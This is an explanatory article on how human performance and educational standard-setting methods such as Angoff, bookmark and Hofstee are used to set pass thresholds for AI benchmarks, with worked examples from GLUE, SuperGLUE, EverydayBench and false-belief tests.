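# Using Human Performance to Set Pass Thresholds for AI Evaluations

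## What does it mean to set a pass mark by human performance?

Researchers test AI systems much as schools test pupils. They set questions, mark the answers and report a score. A score of 72 out of 100 could be poor or excellent, depending on the questions, so designers of AI tests often give the same questions to people and base the pass mark on how well they do. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from educational testing.

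A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that results from different systems can be compared. A *human baseline* is the measured or estimated performance of a stated group of people, the *reference group*, on a test that AI systems also take. A *pass threshold*, or *cut score*, is the lowest score that passes. In running, the benchmark might be a measured five-kilometre course, the baseline might be the average time of a local club's members, and the pass threshold might be a race organiser's qualifying time.

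The baseline measures how people perform, and someone then has to decide where to set the threshold. An organiser who knows that club members average 27 minutes may still require 25 or accept 30. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide for American educators by Zieky and Perie, states that "no purely objective methods exist" for making that decision.

Human performance remains a natural reference point because almost everyone has a sense of what people can and cannot do, which they can't get from a raw benchmark score. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparison with people is also directly relevant to whether a system could take over human work and what risks it brings.

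### Rank in a group, or command of a subject

A class spends a year learning 250 hard-to-spell words and then takes a test on a sample of them, and one pupil spells 90 per cent correctly. The teacher can report that the pupil has mastered about 90 per cent of the list. This is a *criterion-referenced* judgment, which compares the score with a description of what must be done, regardless of how many people can do it. The teacher can also report that the pupil did better than 78 per cent of a comparison group, which is a *norm-referenced* judgment. The example comes from ASCD's *Criterion Referenced Measurement Half a Century Wasted*, a retrospective on criterion-referenced measurement, which the psychologist Robert Glaser introduced in 1963. The same answers might have placed the pupil at the 30th percentile of a stronger group or the 98th of a weaker one. The two terms therefore describe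 ways of interpreting a score, and a single test can support both.

A threshold set at the average human score is norm-referenced, meaning that it judges a system by comparison with people. Glaser was concerned that such comparisons become uninformative when nearly everyone scores close to full marks. He worked on teaching materials so effective that this happened, and teachers could learn nothing from ranking their pupils. The same problem arises when benchmark designers choose tasks that people find easy. If the average human score is 100%, a system can match it but not beat it, however capable the system is.

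A fixed number is not enough to make a threshold criterion-referenced. In ASCD's account, the criterion is the described body of knowledge, here the list of 250 words, and the 90 per cent mark is a separate decision. A benchmark with a pass mark of 90 but no clear description of what its questions cover therefore has no criterion.

### Which people, which statistic, which rule

Setting a threshold from human scores requires deciding whose scores to use, how to reduce them to one number, and how a system's score must compare with that number to pass. A hypothetical example shows how much each decision matters.

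Five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) take a 100-question reasoning test and score 50, 76, 78, 80 and 86. Their mean is 74 and their median is 78. The mean is lower because it is more affected by the score of 50, which was perhaps due to inattention. If the five voted on every question, their joint answers might score 90, higher than any of them scored alone, since people tend to get different questions wrong. Five specialists average 88 on the same test. An AI system scores 72, and its developers have announced that a system passes if it comes within three points of the crowd workers' mean.

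| Change to the threshold | Lowest passing score | Result for a score of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| None (crowd workers, mean, within three points) | 71 | Pass |
| People: specialists | 85 | Fail |
| Statistic: median | 75 | Fail |
| Statistic: best individual | 83 | Fail |
| Statistic: pooled team | 87 | Fail |
| Rule: match the mean | 74 | Fail |
| Rule: exceed the mean | 75 | Fail |

The system's answers are the same in every row. It passed originally partly because one careless worker scored 50. Without that score, the mean of the other four is 80 and the pass mark rises to 77. The mean of five people is a shaky estimate, which can justify a margin below the baseline, but could just as well justify requiring a system to beat the baseline by three points.

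The human baselines used in practice vary as widely as those in the table. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and its quiz program Watson played the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, so the best available people set the bar. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers who test language systems often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely". Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, must state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. If developers summarize the human scores with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one they use for the model, they must justify that choice.

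### How human scores became the finishing line: GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers commonly began treating the human score as the endpoint for a benchmark around 2019. GLUE, a benchmark released in 2018, combined nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into one average score. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gave GLUE its first uniform human baseline. Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and rejected anyone who got less than 65 per cent of the practice examples right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and on most tasks the majority answer counted as the human answer. The average human score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system in May 2019.

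Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, with reason. At telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, their workers scored 66.4 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 100, while an earlier panel of linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3. At deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the best system beat the workers by more than 12 points, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs.

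The lead lasted about six weeks. By early July 2019 a system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, and in *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress well. They replaced it with eight tasks chosen to be too hard for the systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. The best system they tried averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people.

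That 89.8 combines majority votes with individual scores, from people screened in quite different ways. Declerck and colleagues traced how each part was measured. For four of the eight tasks, the SuperGLUE team collected the human scores itself. It admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median in training, and took the majority vote of five workers on each of 100 sampled questions. The other four figures came from earlier papers with their own procedures. For one of these tasks, which tests word meanings, the human score of 80 is an average of individuals' scores.

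Microsoft's model DeBERTa still passed the human average on 29 December 2020 with a score of 89.9, as its developers reported in *DeBERTa* (2020), and a version that combined several copies of the model soon reached 90.3. The AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field, cautioned that beating the human average did not mean beating people on every task. The single DeBERTa model led people on three of the eight tasks and trailed on five. Its largest lead came on MultiRC, a reading test in which several answers can be right, where it scored about 76 to the human 67. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. The human score on MultiRC is also among the least trustworthy, because nobody has published what its annotators earned, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay might explain their high error rate.

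In another recalculation, *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) puts people ahead of DeBERTa because it includes two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. It reports scores of 88.7 for people and 87.6 for DeBERTa, using the geometric mean, which penalises a single weak result more heavily than the ordinary average does. Over the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa stays ahead under the geometric mean, by roughly 89.9 to 89.1.

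By 2023, the human entry had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and twenty-third on the GLUE leaderboard. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers still typically call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They would prefer tests of people and AI systems working together.

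### What people claim on the strength of a pass

"Solved" is vague, and a pass usually has to support a more specific claim. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that a benchmark score is evidence from which someone infers a capability, and that this inference needs a stated account of what it means to be capable at the task. Three claims are common in AI evaluation, and the same threshold will rarely suit all three.

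The claim that a system is "human-level" compares it with people, so a norm-referenced bar suits it, as long as it is clear which people are meant. The median adult is enough for a claim that the system is "as good as a typical person", but "better than anyone" requires a comparison with the champion. Romero and colleagues object that "human-level" claims in practice depend on the benchmark and on whichever people were easy to recruit. They would rather ask what share of the world's population could succeed at tasks of a given difficulty, which has a definite answer even when it is hard to find.

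Whether a system is fit for a job depends on what the work requires. Most adults would fail an examination in anaesthetics, so a system that matched their average would not be fit for use in an operating theatre. For undemanding work, the average person may be far better than necessary. Zieky and Perie give the example of a university that admits graduate students whose first language is not English. Its English and mathematics departments may need different cut scores on the same language test, and one compromise score could be wrong for both. Examiners who set such scores often picture a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough to pass. A single total can also hide a system's capability profile, its strengths and weaknesses across separate abilities, and a job may depend on an ability in which the system is weak.

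A pass can also support the claim that a system is capable enough to need safeguards, such as limits on who may use it for laboratory work with pathogens. In that case a high score is unwelcome. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which reproduces terms from the National Council on Measurement in Education, defines a cut score as a point at which people start to report, interpret or act on scores differently. This definition covers safeguards too, because it doesn't require passing to be an achievement. The pass mark for requiring safeguards may need to be well below expert level. The invented system that scored 72 is far below the specialists' average of 88, but it might still score well above a person who wanted its help to do damage.

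### False passes and false fails

Any pass threshold will produce some wrong verdicts. A *false pass* occurs when a system clears the threshold without the competence that the threshold represents, and a *false fail* occurs when a system has that competence but misses the threshold. In a driving test, a weak driver who happens to get an easy route may pass, and a good driver who panics may fail. Raising the threshold generally reduces false passes but increases false fails, and lowering it does the reverse. Zieky and Perie therefore want policymakers to decide whether it is better to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass.

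Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse for an AI system depends on the claim being tested. An employer who relies on a false pass puts an incompetent system to work, while a false fail causes some delay and a missed saving. When the test decides whether a system needs safeguards, a false fail is usually worse, because a dangerous system is then released without them. A developer who reuses a demanding threshold from the first setting in the second therefore makes this mistake more likely.

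Both errors can arise on a single question. One model of test-taking that Jo and Wilson describe gives every question a guess probability, the chance that someone without the necessary skills answers correctly, and a slip probability, the chance that someone with those skills answers incorrectly. A longer test removes much of this error for human candidates, because lucky guesses and careless slips tend to even out. Jo and Wilson doubt that the same holds for AI systems, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings of the model and the instructions that surround the test. If the instructions lower a system's score on every question, adding more questions will make a false fail look more certain without correcting it.

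## How do examiners decide what a barely competent person would score?

Examiners used to set many pass marks by comparing candidates with each other. A licensing board might fail everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the average, so the pass mark fell whenever a weak group sat the test. According to *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a training module for American test developers, methods based on a judgment of adequate performance had replaced this practice by the 1970s. Deriving a pass mark systematically is called *standard setting*. Typically, a panel of experts describes a borderline candidate and then works out what that person would score.

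Cizek, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, distinguishes the performance standard from the passing score. The standard is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", and the passing score is the point on the scale that represents it. In a driving test, the standard might be that a person can drive alone in ordinary traffic without endangering anyone, and the passing score might be fifteen minor errors or fewer. A panel can choose the wrong standard or a passing score that doesn't match it.

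### Estimating the answers question by question

The best-known method comes from a 1971 book chapter by the American psychometrician William Angoff. Judges go through the test one item at a time and estimate what fraction of borderline candidates would answer each item correctly. The cut score is the sum of those fractions. Suppose three judges rate a five-item test:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
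|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Out of 100 borderline candidates, the panel expects 90 to get the first item right and 30 to get the last. The cut score is 3.1 out of 5, or 62%. Judge B alone would have set it at 68% and Judge A at 58%. A larger panel usually gives a steadier average, though Cizek warns that the standard formula for the average's error assumes judges are drawn at random, which they seldom are.

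A candidate can't score 3.1 on five right-or-wrong items, so the cut has to be rounded. Cizek advises rounding up, which gives 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the panel's estimates are correct and the answers are independent, a borderline candidate would have about a 35% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 74% chance of scoring at least 3, so rounding makes a large difference on a test this short. On a 50-item test with the same mix of difficulties, the cut would be exactly 31 and would need no rounding.

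Most examiners now use a modified form with more than one round of estimates. In the version that the University of Edinburgh (2024) gives its medical and veterinary examiners, the judges first describe the borderline student together and then make their estimates independently. They meet to discuss any item on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2 (only item 4 in the example). Each judge then estimates again, alone, and the organiser averages the results. If Judge C lowered the estimate for item 4 from 0.7 to 0.4 and the others kept theirs, the cut would fall to 3.0, or 60%. A panel can agree on a wrong estimate, so the organiser later compares the estimates with how real students answered.

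Judges need to have the same person in mind, so Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) puts the definition of the borderline candidate first. At the National University of Singapore, organisers give judges a written guide with three criteria before they begin. *Enhancing standard setting* reports that judges new to the method were the most likely to cite those criteria when justifying their estimates.

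Two other methods work through the test item by item. In Nedelsky's method (1954), judges cross out the multiple-choice options that a borderline student could rule out and assume that the student guesses among the rest. If the student can rule out two of five options, the chance of success is one in three, and a test of 50 such items has a cut score of 17. The method's weakness is that an item can never have a value between one half and one, because a student who is left with two options has a chance of exactly one half. Cizek cites this as a possible reason why the method often produces low cut scores. In Ebel's method (1972), judges sort the items by difficulty and importance, then decide what percentage of each group a borderline candidate should get right. A panel can therefore require full marks on easy, essential items and very low marks on obscure ones.

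### Starting from candidates, or from an ordered test

Judges who know the candidates don't need to imagine a barely competent person. In the borderline-group method, teachers or supervisors pick out the candidates they consider borderline, and the median test score of that group becomes the cut score. In the contrasting-groups method, they sort candidates into competent and not yet competent, and examiners compare the two groups' scores. Examiners usually set the cut score where the two distributions cross, but can move it if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Both methods need a judgment of competence from outside the test, such as one based on months of supervised work. If supervisors mistake diligence for competence, that mistake will affect the cut score.

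Judges using the bookmark method, which Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced in 1996, don't have to estimate a probability for every item. The organisers give the test to real candidates and print the items in order from easiest to hardest. Each judge places a bookmark at the first item that a borderline candidate would have less than a set chance, usually two-thirds, of answering correctly.

An item-response model converts the bookmark into a score. It places people and items on a single scale, so the chance of success depends on the distance between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes a test of what people know about AI and models the chance of success on each item as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability.

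A judge who agreed with the Angoff panel's averages would put the bookmark at the third item, because its average of 0.6 is less than two-thirds. The borderline candidate's ability then lies between the level that gives a two-thirds chance of success on item 2 and the level that gives the same chance on item 3. Under the simplest item-response model, people at those two levels would average 2.4 and 3.4 out of 5. The Angoff cut of 3.1 falls between those scores, and the gap would be much narrower in a booklet with dozens of items.

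All of these methods can produce a cut that fails an unacceptable share of the candidates. The Hofstee method is a compromise meant to prevent this. Judges state the lowest and highest cuts and failure rates they would accept. Suppose they would accept a cut between 50 and 70 and a failure rate between 5% and 25%. The examiners draw a straight line on a graph from a cut of 50 with 25% failing to a cut of 70 with 5% failing. They then plot the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each cut, and set the cut where this curve crosses the line. If 15% of candidates scored below 60, the cut is 60. In a weaker year, when 20% scored below 55, it would be 55.

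The Hofstee method thus brings back some of the ranking that the other methods removed. Edinburgh allows it as a correction when an Angoff result looks wrong. *Standard Setting Methods*, a critique from advocates of item-response models, objects that traditional methods such as Angoff's give useful results only after adjustments that "alter and corrupt" the standard. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also largely rule out the Hofstee method in licensing. Under the 1999 edition, as quoted by Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) in *Setting Performance Standards*, the level required for a licence should depend on what the occupation demands, and examiners should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

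### Basic, Proficient and Advanced

Many tests need more than one cut score. EdTech Books' *Developing Criteria and Setting Cut Scores* reports that standardized criterion-referenced tests usually have two or three. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of American pupils, has three, which are the minimum scores for its Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels. To set them by Angoff's method, a panel has to imagine three borderline pupils, one for each level, and estimate how each would do on every item.

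The panel works from a written description of what pupils at each level can do. Cizek and colleagues argue that a vague description gives the panel little help, but a detailed one will be false of many pupils, because a pupil's level depends on the total score. Some pupils at the Basic level will have mastered skills listed under Proficient, and others will lack skills listed under Basic.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the NAEP levels in 1993. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1999 that the process for setting them was fundamentally flawed. It considered the judges' task difficult and confusing, and found their ratings inconsistent across different types of item. This matters because if judges are severe about multiple-choice items and lenient about written answers, a change in the mix of items will move the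 cut even when the judges' view of what a Proficient pupil can do stays the same.

### The charge that cut scores are arbitrary

The education researcher Gene Glass made the strongest attack on standard setting in 1978. He called the judges' decisions "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined" and argued that every attempt to set a standard was either openly arbitrary or followed from arbitrary premises. James Block and James Popham replied the same year. Glass's critics argued either that standard setting was not arbitrary or that it was arbitrary only in that it relied on judgment, which does not make it capricious.

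In the following years, Glass's opponents conceded some of his points. Many early standard setters had assumed that a correct cut score existed and that their task was to estimate it. Cizek quotes Richard Jaeger, a leading researcher in the field, who wrote in 1989 that a right answer does not exist except perhaps in the minds of the judges. Cizek himself defends standard setting on procedural grounds, comparing it to due process in law, where a decision is accepted because qualified people followed rational rules they had set in advance.

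Following a proper procedure is, by itself, a weak answer to Glass's objection, because two properly run panels can set different cut scores. Cizek and colleagues themselves describe how an opening talk can influence a panel. A senior official who tells the judges that earlier exams were too easy is urging them to set a high cut score.

Kane's distinction answers the charge better. Choosing a performance standard is a policy decision, and people can give reasons for it as they do for a speed limit. Translating that standard into a passing score relies on a factual claim that people who score above it can generally do what the standard requires. If half of the drivers who passed a test had an accident within a month, nearly everyone would agree that the passing score was too low. Evidence of this kind can rule out many passing scores, but it can't show that 62% is a better choice than 64%,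 and to that extent Glass was right.

### What the methods assume about the candidate

Every method relies on some regularity in how people perform. The most important is that items hard for one candidate are hard for the others too. Bookmark judges need this because they work from a single ordering of the items, and Angoff judges because they imagine one typical borderline candidate.

The five-item test shows how much the meaning of a total score depends on this assumption. A candidate who fits the panel's estimates has about a 15% chance of getting only the three easiest items right, and less than a 0.2% chance of getting only the three hardest right. Both patterns earn 3 out of 5. With human candidates, an examiner can ignore the second pattern and read the total as a measure of competence, but an AI system for which the order of difficulty is reversed would reach the same total with very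 different abilities.

Examiners also assume that someone who does well on a sample of a subject will tend to do well on the rest of it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological measurement to language models, notes that a fairly small number of underlying abilities can account for the differences between people across many mental tasks. This supports the assumption for people but does not establish it for machines. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) argues that an AI program's abilities and disabilities do not match those of any human who has ever existed.

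Angoff judges also draw on their experience of teaching weak students to estimate roughly how many would miss a question. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system that is barely competent to practise medicine. A panel could still write a performance standard for such a system, but it would have little basis for deciding what score meets that standard.

### Borrowed and improvised pass marks in AI testing

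A search found no AI benchmark whose designers had a panel set the pass mark by one of these methods. Some researchers instead give AI systems a human examination and keep its pass mark. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) does this with 30 examinations for professional software testers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 27 of them and the older GPT-5.1 passed 28. GPT-5.2 scored 64.1% on one of the three it failed, so it would have passed that examination if the pass mark had been slightly lower.

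A pass mark can also lose its meaning when researchers use only part of an examination. The benchmark in *Mind the Gap* (2026) consists of 200 practical tasks from China's national examination in office software, such as formatting documents and building pivot tables. People need 60 points out of 100 to pass, but the full examination also includes multiple-choice questions about computing, so a system that scored 60 on the practical tasks alone would not have passed in the examiners' sense.

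*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, comes closest to formal standard setting. Hospital physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians marked each answer against 30 criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers set the pass mark at 10. They describe this as following the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, but nobody sorted acceptable answers from unacceptable ones or picked out the barely acceptable ones, which are the defining steps of those methods. The pass mark is therefore based on the average for a reference group, and 80 of the 135 physicians in the pool were residents, who are still in specialist training.

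The median physician answer met only 9 criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would fail a threshold that the researchers derived from physicians. If most of these physicians are competent to treat patients, that threshold is well above minimum competence, at least for this way of marking.

Other researchers have brought psychometrics into AI testing without setting a new cut score. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2024) compared several language models with 56 human populations in eighth-grade mathematics, and its results differed from those of ordinary benchmark scoring. Kassab used language models as Angoff judges for a medical examination, alongside faculty members.

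### How much the choice of cut matters

Without a panel or a human baseline, designers often choose a percentage themselves. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. The benchmark has 77 everyday jobs for AI agents, such as planning a trip or comparing products on the live web. An AI grader scores each component of the finished work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what scores of 1, 3 and 5 require. An agent passes a task if its weighted total is at least 85% and no component scores below 3.

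Huang and colleagues then recalculated the results with other cut scores, using 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model, surrounding software and reasoning-effort setting. For each cut score, the table gives the percentage of runs that pass and the correlation between the resulting ranking of the 19 combinations and the ranking at 85%.

| Cut | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Correlation with 85% ranking |
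|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86 | 85.71 | 51.95 | 48.05 | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09 | 75.32 | 40.26 | 37.66 | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72 | 54.55 | 24.68 | 29.87 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 18.39 | 33.77 | 15.58 | 15.58 | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38 | 11.69 | 7.79 | 9.09 | 0.868 |

The ranking of agents barely changes until the highest cut, although agents with similar results can swap places, as Haiku and Terra do between 80% and 85%. The threshold therefore matters less to someone who only wants to know which agent is better. But whether Opus 5.5 completes most of the 77 jobs depends on the cut, since it passes 42 at 85% and 26 at 90%. The benchmark's reason for using 85% is that it requires work better than "good" on average, with top marks on a substantial share of the components. That is a sensible description of good work, but it doesn't establish whether work scoring 84% would be unfit to use.

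The rule that no component may score below 3 is an example of what medical examiners call conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate must pass each part separately. Under compensatory scoring, strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Teaching slides from IIUM (2025), a Malaysian university, illustrate the difference with three clinical cases, which a student must pass either individually or on their combined mark. Dropping the rule in EverydayBench barely changes the overall pass rate at the 85% cut, raising it from 31.72% to 32.06%.

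OpenAI's LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks written by working life scientists, is compensatory. A response passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points on that task's marking scheme. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) prints the scheme for one task, which asks for an analysis of tissue from a cervical cancer and a recommendation of targeted treatments. The scheme has 76 points, including 10 for identifying which parts of the tissue are tumour. A response could in principle miss those 10, earn all the others and pass with 87%, though that mistake would probably lead to errors in some of the later answers.

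The threshold also changes how large the gap between two systems appears. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model, averaged 57.6% of the available points and GPT-5.5 averaged 51.9%, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. Their pass rates were 36.1% and 25.7%, a gap of 10.4 points. On roughly 14% of tasks, models earned substantial credit but failed. Liu and colleagues define the pass rate without explaining how they derived the 70% threshold. A different threshold could widen or narrow the gap in pass rates, depending on how many of each model's responses score near 70%.

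The grader's strictness can move a result across the cut just as easily. On EverydayBench, if the AI grader had given every run five more points, about 44% of runs would have passed the 85% cut instead of 32%. Huang and colleagues checked their grader against two human annotators, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but it does not measure how strict the grader is.

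*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured strictness directly by having 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination on its scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human marks and the strictest scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not detect strictness, because a grader who takes 150 points off every essay leaves their order unchanged.

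Sunkavalli then applied a pass mark of 600. Amazon's Nova Lite was the most severe of the cheap graders, and 56% of all the essays failed under its marks but would have passed under the human ones. He used 100 human-marked essays to correct the model's average severity, and false fails fell to 10% of the essays, so severity had caused most but not all of the original errors. However, false passes rose from 1% to 16%, which left about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

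Two trained human raters marked a second set of essays, written in English. With one rater's marks as the reference and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the other rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncorrected AI graders wrongly failed between 11% and 86%. These results come from a preprint by a single researcher, who labels the pass-mark analysis exploratory. The Brazilian human marks come from essay-correction websites of uncertain accuracy. Students wrote the essays, so the figures do not carry over directly to marking AI output.

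Upgrading a grader to a newer version can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the same Brazilian essays fell by 133 points. Benchmark designers who made such an upgrade but kept the old pass mark would see pass rates drop. They could mistake this for a decline in the systems under test unless they had both versions mark the same answers.

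## What separates minimum competence from mature competence?

A minimum bar requires only the least performance that justifies a stated claim or role. A borderline candidate is at the bottom of the competent range. Many claims about AI concern the top of that range, for example that a system understands people as an adult does, works like an expert, or can do a job unsupervised. Such claims require mature competence, which is the high, broad and reliable performance of a fully developed adult or practitioner.

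"Mature" can mean adult rather than childlike, expert rather than novice, or reliable rather than occasionally successful. A test-taker can be mature in one sense but not another. A ten-year-old chess prodigy plays at an expert level, unlike an adult who learned the rules last week. A gifted surgeon who sometimes operates drunk is an expert but isn't reliable. Designers who require mature competence therefore have to specify which people they are comparing the system with and how often it must succeed.

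### Adult or child

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test children's *theory of mind*, their grasp of what other people think. In one task, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the child has to say what someone who has read only the label will expect to find inside. Three-year-olds tend to say popcorn, and most children answer correctly by about age five. If a designer borrows this test for AI, the minimum bar is the score of children at the age when most of them pass, and the mature bar is an adult's score.

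In a study published in 2024, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks and gave them to language models. Each task had eight versions: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character knows the truth, and reversed copies of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 questions across the eight versions correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

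Other researchers soon found that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman told GPT-3.5 that the bag of popcorn was transparent, and the model still predicted that the character would expect chocolate. Romero and colleagues cite later work by Natalie Shapira and others as evidence that the models relied on shallow heuristics and that their apparent ability was brittle. Kosinski's variants guard against some of these shortcuts, since a model that always predicts a false belief would fail them.

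Even if GPT-4's 75% is sound, it shows only that the model answered written questions about false beliefs correctly roughly as often as six-year-olds answer similar questions. A six-year-old who passes has also spent years arguing, keeping secrets and comforting friends, so a child's score is a sign of much wider social competence. A language model may have learned to answer questions about these stories from text that includes many like them, so its "mental age" on the test is weak evidence of how it would handle a quarrel.

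Nearly all adults pass the simple false-belief stories, so measuring adult competence requires a harder test. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did worse than people at detecting a *faux pas*, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something.

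GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are not good evidence about the models of late 2026. Better tests are also scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for profiling systems on ten mental faculties, lists social cognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education, because the knowledge and abilities that real situations demand usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is harder to test than proficiency, because one false-belief test cannot establish it, however difficult the test is. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness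 in even one faculty to fail at some everyday tasks that most people can do.

### Expert or novice

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to grade AI systems from novice to expert. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It defines five levels of performance above "No AI" and applies them both to general systems and to narrow ones built for a single kind of task.

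| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
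| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

From level 2 upwards, the reference group is adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a level overall, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. They do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high and below 100%. They also propose no benchmark, so every placement in the table is an estimate.

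This scale has no level for minimum competence as examiners use the term, which would usually fall somewhere between an unskilled person and the median skilled adult. If the licensing examination works, an electrician at the 10th percentile of licensed electricians can still wire a house safely. An AI system that matched that electrician would be well short of the Competent level.

A percentile threshold can also be too lenient. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, hired experienced professionals to attempt software tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report that these people often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks, partly because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early. A system that only matched these skilled adults on such tasks would fail more often than it succeeded.

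The result also depends on who counts as having the skill. "Adults who possess the relevant skill" could mean, for example, everyone who can program or only those who do so for a living. Suppose 1,000 people can program, 200 of them are professionals, and every professional is better than every amateur. A system that outperforms 900 of the 1,000 is at the 90th percentile, which makes it Expert. Compared with the professionals alone, it outperforms 100 of 200, which makes it only Competent.

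DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, shows how these difficulties combine. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert because its images are better than most people can draw, but their stated comparison is with people who can draw well, and most people can't. They don't rate it Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible lettering. A publisher might decide that the same failures make it unfit for work a median illustrator could do, since a typical professional draws hands with the right number of fingers.

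Percentiles also compress the highest levels of skill. The 99th percentile includes both the best person in a hundred and the best in a million. Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead. If the base is 10, a task that one person in 10 could do is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in 1,000 is level 3. This separates the highest levels of skill and ties each level to task difficulty. But the scale still measures rarity, so someone has to decide how rare an ability a given job requires.

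A percentile indicates competence when the people in the reference group are known to be good enough and the test covers what the work demands. A Competent rating then supports the claim that a system could replace a typical practitioner without lowering the average standard. An Expert rating supports the stronger claim that the system could advise on cases where a typical practitioner would want a second opinion. In their safety policies, developers instead use novice and expert bars to decide what safeguards a model needs.

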